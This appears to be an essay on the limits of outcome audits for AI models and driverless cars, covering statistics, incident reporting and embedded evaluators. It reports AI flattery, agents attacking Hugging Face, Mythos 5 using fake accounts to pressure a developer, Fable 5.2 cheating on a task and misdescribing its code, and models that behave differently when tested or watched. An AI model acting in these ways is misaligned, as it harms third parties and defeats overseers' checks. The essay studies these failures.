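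One of the changes had been to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that this change and others had probably weakened the part of its training that kept flattery in check. The company had run the kind of randomised experiment that the comparison with medicines calls for, but the experiment measured approval, and the flattering model scored better. People exposed the defect by reading individual conversations and objecting to them.

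OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process, and it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Flattery remained a wider problem after the update was gone. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better, so developers who train on user ratings still have reason to be careful.

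### An attack on another company

OpenAI learned of a different kind of defect in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face during a coding benchmark. The agents would attack another company to solve the problems, and OpenAI could not have learned this from a benchmark score, which measures only whether the problems were solved.

Apollo Research tests AI models for signs that they work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. An audit limited to released products would have missed it for the same reason. Outcome audits of AI agents therefore have to cover what the agents do inside the company, including during training.

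Investigators couldn't explain the agents' behavior from the attack alone, so they had to read the agents' written reasoning. There was so much evidence that the outside investigators had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents" (quoted by VandeHei and Allen). So even an audit of past events may depend on models that the auditors can't fully explain or trust.

### What each kind of access adds

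These cases show that auditors can find serious defects without white-box access. But which defects they can find, and how well they can explain them, depends on what other information they have.

| What the auditors can use | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Records of outputs and results | Whether the system works for the people it is used on | Missed sepsis cases |
| Black-box access | Tests on groups or situations that are rare in the records | Photographs of darker-skinned women |
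| Training objective and data | Causes that come from the design | Predicting cost instead of illness |
| Logs and written reasoning | The steps that led to an incident | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Weights and activations | Evidence that the model didn't put into words | Unspoken suspicion of a test |
| Staff and company records | Whether safeguards work in practice, and what the company already knows | Evaluators inside laboratories |

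Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said that auditors need the right expertise and consistent methods as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeating another auditor's test may require the model's weights. An agent includes the software around the model, and better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an auditor who tests the model alone may misjudge the agent.

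### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some of them work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its use and talk to employees. They can also check whether a company keeps its safety commitments.

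Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, in September. Accenture has a conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying for the work and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither was available yet.

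A month later, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in certain sensitive categories. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories.

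METR's first report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

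Readers of that report therefore know that something is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. The published sepsis study, by contrast, included its definition of sepsis and its results, so Epic and everyone else could argue about them.

OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Their tasks differ:

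- Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
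- Goodfire will analyse the insides of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

The agreements limit what the public will learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap, since the Hugging Face incident arose during development. OpenAI can also ask for confidential information to be removed. But a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce may tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

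Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the arrangement.

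Critics had expected more access after Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

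### Duties to report incidents

Evaluators depend on agreements with the companies, but some laws now require companies to report serious incidents. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours starting in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Since 2021, American regulators have also required companies to report certain self-driving car crashes, which helps outsiders check safety records such as Waymo's.

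The state laws target catastrophes, so they will supply little data about ordinary defects. California's definition covers events such as deaths and injuries caused by loss of control over a leading model. The law would not have required anyone to report the biased health-risk scores, the missed sepsis cases, the misread faces or the update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

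## What measuring outcomes after deployment cannot reveal

Many defects would stay hidden even if the law required companies to report every bad result. Some are too rare to have caused any harm yet. Others affect results that nobody can record, or that look normal in the records.

### Failures that haven't happened yet

A clean record proves less than people tend to think. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and one use has no effect on the next. The probability that it gets through *n* uses without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By the usual convention, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

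(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a chatbot answers 10,000 test questions without a dangerous reply, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, by what statisticians call the rule of three. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would produce 30,000 dangerous replies a day, though the true number might be zero. To lower the upper limit to one a day, testers would need 300 million trials without a dangerous reply, which equals three days of use by all users.

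An outcome audit covers far more cases than a test before release, so it can reveal rarer faults, but only after they have happened.

### Miles without a death

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used the same reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles Americans drive. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

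Measuring the death rate precisely takes much longer. To estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. The cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that it may be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until very many of them are on the roads, and by then the public is taking part in the test.

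Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has almost reached the smaller figure. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Waymo considers this too few miles for a statistically meaningful result on deaths and doesn't report them separately, so the mileage total doesn't mean there were no deaths.

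Waymo's driving record is long enough to measure more common outcomes. The company reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

The same cars had a fault that these figures don't reflect. They drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026), and in June Waymo recalled more than 3,800 of them to change their software. Waymo had started offering freeway rides to the public only the previous November. The incidents couldn't have affected the comparison with human drivers, because Waymo leaves freeways out of it and no car hit anything. More miles on city streets wouldn't have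 made the fault show up in the statistics.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Testers can learn more from a small sample if they record how close the model came to failing, as well as whether it failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues measure this closeness by the probability that a model answers a question with a particular harmful output. A developer can estimate this probability even when it is tiny and the output never appears.

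Suppose testers try 1,000 questions. For 100 of them, the probability of a harmful reply is above one in a million. For 10 it is above one in 100,000, and for a single question it is above one in 10,000. Questions become ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in probability. If that pattern continues, one question in a million will have at least a one in ten chance of producing a harmful reply. At 100 million uses a day, users would ask about 100 such questions daily, even though no question in the test came close to a one in ten chance.

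The real method models the shape of the curve more carefully, and the forecast depends heavily on that shape. If each tenfold rise made questions 20 times rarer instead of ten, the forecast would drop from 100 a day to about 12. Jones and colleagues compared two ways of extending the curve. Their Gumbel-tail method successfully predicted the frequency of behaviours that had not appeared in the evaluation. The other method assumed that the probabilities follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). It underestimated the most extreme values only moderately, but this made its forecasts of frequency far too low.

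This improves on the rule of three, which uses only the count of failures. But it still depends on testers naming the behaviour they are worried about, and on users asking roughly the kinds of questions that the testers asked. A forecast based on questions about cooking and homework has little bearing on how the model will respond to someone trying to make it fail.

### Applicants who never got a loan

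Some results never arrive, however long the auditors wait. A lender finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan.

Say a lender's model receives 10,000 applications and approves 6,000. Of those borrowers, 5,700 repay and 300 default, so the model looks good. But its decisions about the other 4,000 applicants could be excellent or terrible:

| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | Correct decisions out of 10,000 | Share correct |
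|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 | 9,700 | 97% |
| 2,000 | 7,700 | 77% |
| 400 | 6,100 | 61% |
| None | 5,700 | 57% |

A lender's records are the same whether or not the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the decision to lend determines which cases get a label such as "repaid". A new model trained on these records learns nothing about the kinds of people the old model refused, and it may go on refusing them for years without anyone finding out that they would have repaid.

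The most direct remedy is to approve a few refused applicants at random. If the lender made loans to 200 of the 4,000 and 20 defaulted, it could estimate that between about 6% and 15% of the whole group would default. Lenders may be willing to lose money on the bad loans, but a hospital could hardly send home randomly chosen patients whom its model classifies as high-risk.

Older records sometimes offer a cheaper way to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. Before the lender had a model, two loan officers may each have handled 1,000 similar applicants. The stricter officer approved 600, of whom 30 defaulted, and the more generous one approved 800, of whom 60 defaulted. The 200 extra loans therefore led to about 30 extra defaults, or 15%. This shows the default rate among borderline applicants, but not among the 200 whom both officers would have refused.

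### Equal results from unequal rules

Auditors often look for discrimination with an outcome test, which compares results between groups but can find discrimination where there is none and miss it where it exists. For example, if approved borrowers from one group default less often than those from another, auditors may infer that the lender set a higher bar for the first group.

Here are two groups of applicants, sorted by their true risk of default:

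| | 2% risk | 5% risk | 8% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 0 | 200 |
| Group B | 600 | 400 | 200 |

Suppose a fair lender approves everyone whose risk of default is 8% or less. In group A, 32 of 1,000 borrowers (3.2%) default. In group B, 48 of 1,200 (4%) default. An auditor who saw only those rates might think the lender was too generous to group B.

An unfair lender treats group A in the same way but refuses anyone in group B whose risk is above 5%. In each group, 32 of 1,000 borrowers default, even though the lender turned away 200 people in group B who were no riskier than the 200 it accepted in group A.

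An average over all borrowers can mislead auditors because it depends on how many safe applicants each group contains, while discrimination concerns the people near the cut-off. It is better to compare people with the same score, as in the study of the health-risk algorithm. This requires access to the scores and some reason to think that a score means the same thing in both groups.

Comparisons between machines and people raise similar difficulties. Police records omit about 32% of injury crashes because nobody reported them, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 74%, so the conclusion that its cars have fewer such crashes doesn't depend on it. The choice of unit could matter more. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, which is one crash in 200 miles. A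 driverless car that travels 100 miles and then hits somebody else's car has one crash in 100 miles, so it looks twice as dangerous. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes, which makes the two rates in this example equal.

A good average can also hide worse results in one place. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), it found that the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, but more per mile than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own figures for Austin, which run to June 2026, show 84% fewer crashes with injuries. The two results cover different years and different kinds of crash, so they don't necessarily conflict,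 but a resident of Austin could have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

### Old results in new conditions

An outcome audit measures past results, which apply to the future only if the users, their requests and the model stay much the same. Engineers call it drift when any of these change and the results change with them.

A model's error rate can rise even if the model doesn't change. A chatbot might make a serious mistake in one coding answer out of 1,000 and in 20 medical answers out of 1,000. If 5% of its questions are medical and the rest are about coding, it makes about 2 serious mistakes per 1,000 answers overall. If it then gains a reputation for being good with symptoms and the medical share rises to 40%, the rate rises to 8.6 per 1,000. An audit done before the shift would have measured the rate correctly, but the rate is now more than four times as high.

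The same difficulty arises when driverless cars enter new places. The cities in Waymo's comparison get hardly any snow, so the comparison doesn't show how the cars drive in it. By November 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), while its published figures covered five areas.

New versions of a model are a more serious problem, because in principle each one starts with no record. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. If ten releases had each driven 27 million miles without a death, then by the rule of three, any one of them could still have a death rate as high as 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

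Pooling data across software versions can also hide a bad release. Suppose the older versions drove 250 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, and a new one drives 20 million miles with 3 per million. The new version's crash rate is five times as high, but the combined rate rises only from 0.6 to 0.78. The reduction relative to Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 falls from 84% to 79%, which looks like ordinary variation.

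Waymo has sensible reasons for pooling miles across versions. Separating them would leave too few miles per version for firm conclusions, and recent releases account for most of the driving. The company also checks each new version against separate safety criteria before releasing it, so it relies on tests and arguments while the version has no results of its own.

### Symptoms without causes

A bad result shows that a system is faulty, but not why, or where else it will fail. Waymo, for example, had to deal with its construction-zone fault more than once. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp. Waymo restricted their driving the next day, but in May seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Cars Drive Into Construction Zones* (McLaughlin, 2026) quotes the federal recall report, which gives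 two explanations joined by "and/or": the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the cars recognised the cones but treated something else as more urgent, the same mistake could happen wherever a car faces two hazards at once, even far from any roadworks. If the cars didn't recognise the zone, engineers should worry about other unusual arrangements of signs and cones. The 13 incidents fit either explanation or a mixture of the two.

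After the recall, three more cars entered a construction closure on 5 November, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California banned the cars from its freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto reports that the regulator cited repeated incursions despite Waymo's corrections, and an incident in which a car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The public record doesn't show whether these incidents had the same cause as the earlier ones. If they did, Waymo's corrections had addressed only a symptom.

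A security incident in July 2026 shows how much work it can take to trace a result to its cause. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 attempts, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving harmful code.

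Two different faults could produce this result. Mythos 5 might have believed that the developer was part of the simulation, in which case clearer information about what was real might have stopped it. Or it might have been willing to harm a real person to finish the task, which clearer information wouldn't change.

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and ran it again. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said this would harm real people. So a simple misunderstanding is at best part of the explanation. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, which nobody could have inferred from one incident with one model.

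### Harms that nobody counts

An outcome audit can count only what somebody has decided to record. California called the drives into construction zones an imminent hazard, but they caused no injuries, so a count of injuries leaves them out. Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes in which its car touched nothing. If a driverless car stops abruptly and two drivers behind it swerve into each other, the crash doesn't count against Waymo. This is reasonable, because police records don't count an untouched human driver's car either, but it means the comparison omits this kind of harm for both Waymo and human drivers.

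Other harms are spread too thinly to notice. Suppose a chatbot's reassuring manner leads a few people to put off seeing a doctor, and raises the yearly risk of a late cancer diagnosis from 10 in 100,000 to 11. With 100 million users, that is 1,000 extra late diagnoses a year. No doctor could say which patients they were, because each would look like one of the 10,000 who would have had a late diagnosis anyway. A randomised trial would need about 16 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

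Evidence of some harms arrives too late to be useful. If a tutoring program leaves children worse at working alone, the effect may take five years to appear. By then, a developer that replaces its model every three months will have released 20 new versions, and it will be hard to tell whether any of them still has the fault.

Other harms have no agreed measure. To test whether a chatbot's answers about politics are biased, people first have to decide what an unbiased answer would be, and they disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about politics. More data won't settle this disagreement, but auditors can publish their standard so that readers who reject it know how to interpret the result.

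### Models that notice a test

The arguments so far depend on a model behaving the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Language models may not, unlike medicines and bridges. It has become common for models to recognize or suspect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, as cheema noted, such suspicion affected a choice in 43% of transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a test by the institute, a pre-release version of the same model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. These figures measure different things, since a model can consider a possibility and then ignore it. And if the model were equally suspicious during ordinary work, its suspicion wouldn't make tests any less representative.

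*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 would cheat less on a tempting task if the instructions mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The model cheated in 34% of attempts without that sentence and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. Anyone who relied on the labelled test of Fable 5.2 would expect 70 cases of cheating in 1,000 tasks and might get 340. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

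The same blogger nearly missed some of the cheating because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sounded so honest that the automatic grader seemed to be wrong. The blogger then looked more closely and found that some numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code.

Models can behave worse in safety tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. A model that thinks a test is about persistence,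 for example, might push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

This supports measuring real use, since Hsu and Arnesen could find the gap only by comparing it with the tests. It also means that nobody can correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that test results are always too favourable.

Measuring outcomes in real use can still mislead, because an AI agent may notice which of its actions people check. Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks. A company reviews 50,000 of them, in folders that the agent can tell are under review, and finds nothing wrong. By the rule of three, no more than 60 of the million tasks should have gone badly. But if the agent misbehaves in 1% of the tasks that it thinks nobody will check, the true number is 9,500. The calculation fails because the reviewed tasks aren't a fair sample. It would work if the company chose tasks at random and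 the agent couldn't detect which ones were under review.

Catching a misbehaving agent may get harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that let people do this and found that many are weakening, some faster than expected. Developers and testers also disagree about what good behaviour proves. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 when researchers investigated the July incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they did better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. In theory, a model can also contain hidden behaviour that no practical test would bring out.

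### Where internal evidence could help

Inspecting a model can't reveal facts that exist only outside it. For example, nobody can learn from the weights whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because that is a fact about the applicant. Inspecting the weights also can't determine which harms people ought to count.

Unequal rules are the easiest problem to solve with better access. An auditor who can see the scores and cut-offs will find the unfair lender's stricter bar for group B at once, without having to interpret a single neuron. Where the unequal treatment happens inside a neural network, auditors can at least change an applicant's group, keep everything else fixed and see whether the score moves. (This can miss discrimination that works through other facts, such as an address.)

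Internal evidence should be most useful for finding causes. If researchers could tell from Mythos 5's internals whether it represented its target as a real person, they wouldn't have to rely on its invalid justifications. Knowing the cause of a fault would also let engineers work out which new situations would trigger it. But the tools aren't dependable enough yet, and they did not improve predictions about natural faults when auditors tried them.

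Tools that examine a model's internals can already reveal that it suspects it is being tested, even when it does not write this down. Such a finding gives investigators a reason to distrust a good result on that test. To learn how the model would have behaved without the suspicion, they would have to suppress it inside the model, run the test again, and show that they had changed nothing else.

Rare failures might be easier to study if the internal state that leads to a failure is more common than the failure itself. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 uses but enters the internal state that can lead to it once in 500. In 10,000 uses, testers would probably see no dangerous action, while a perfect probe would detect the state about 20 times. Real probes also raise false alarms. If a probe did so in 1% of uses, it would add about 100 false alarms to the test, and people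 could check all 120 alarms by hand. At 100 million uses a day, the same probe would raise 1.2 million alarms daily.
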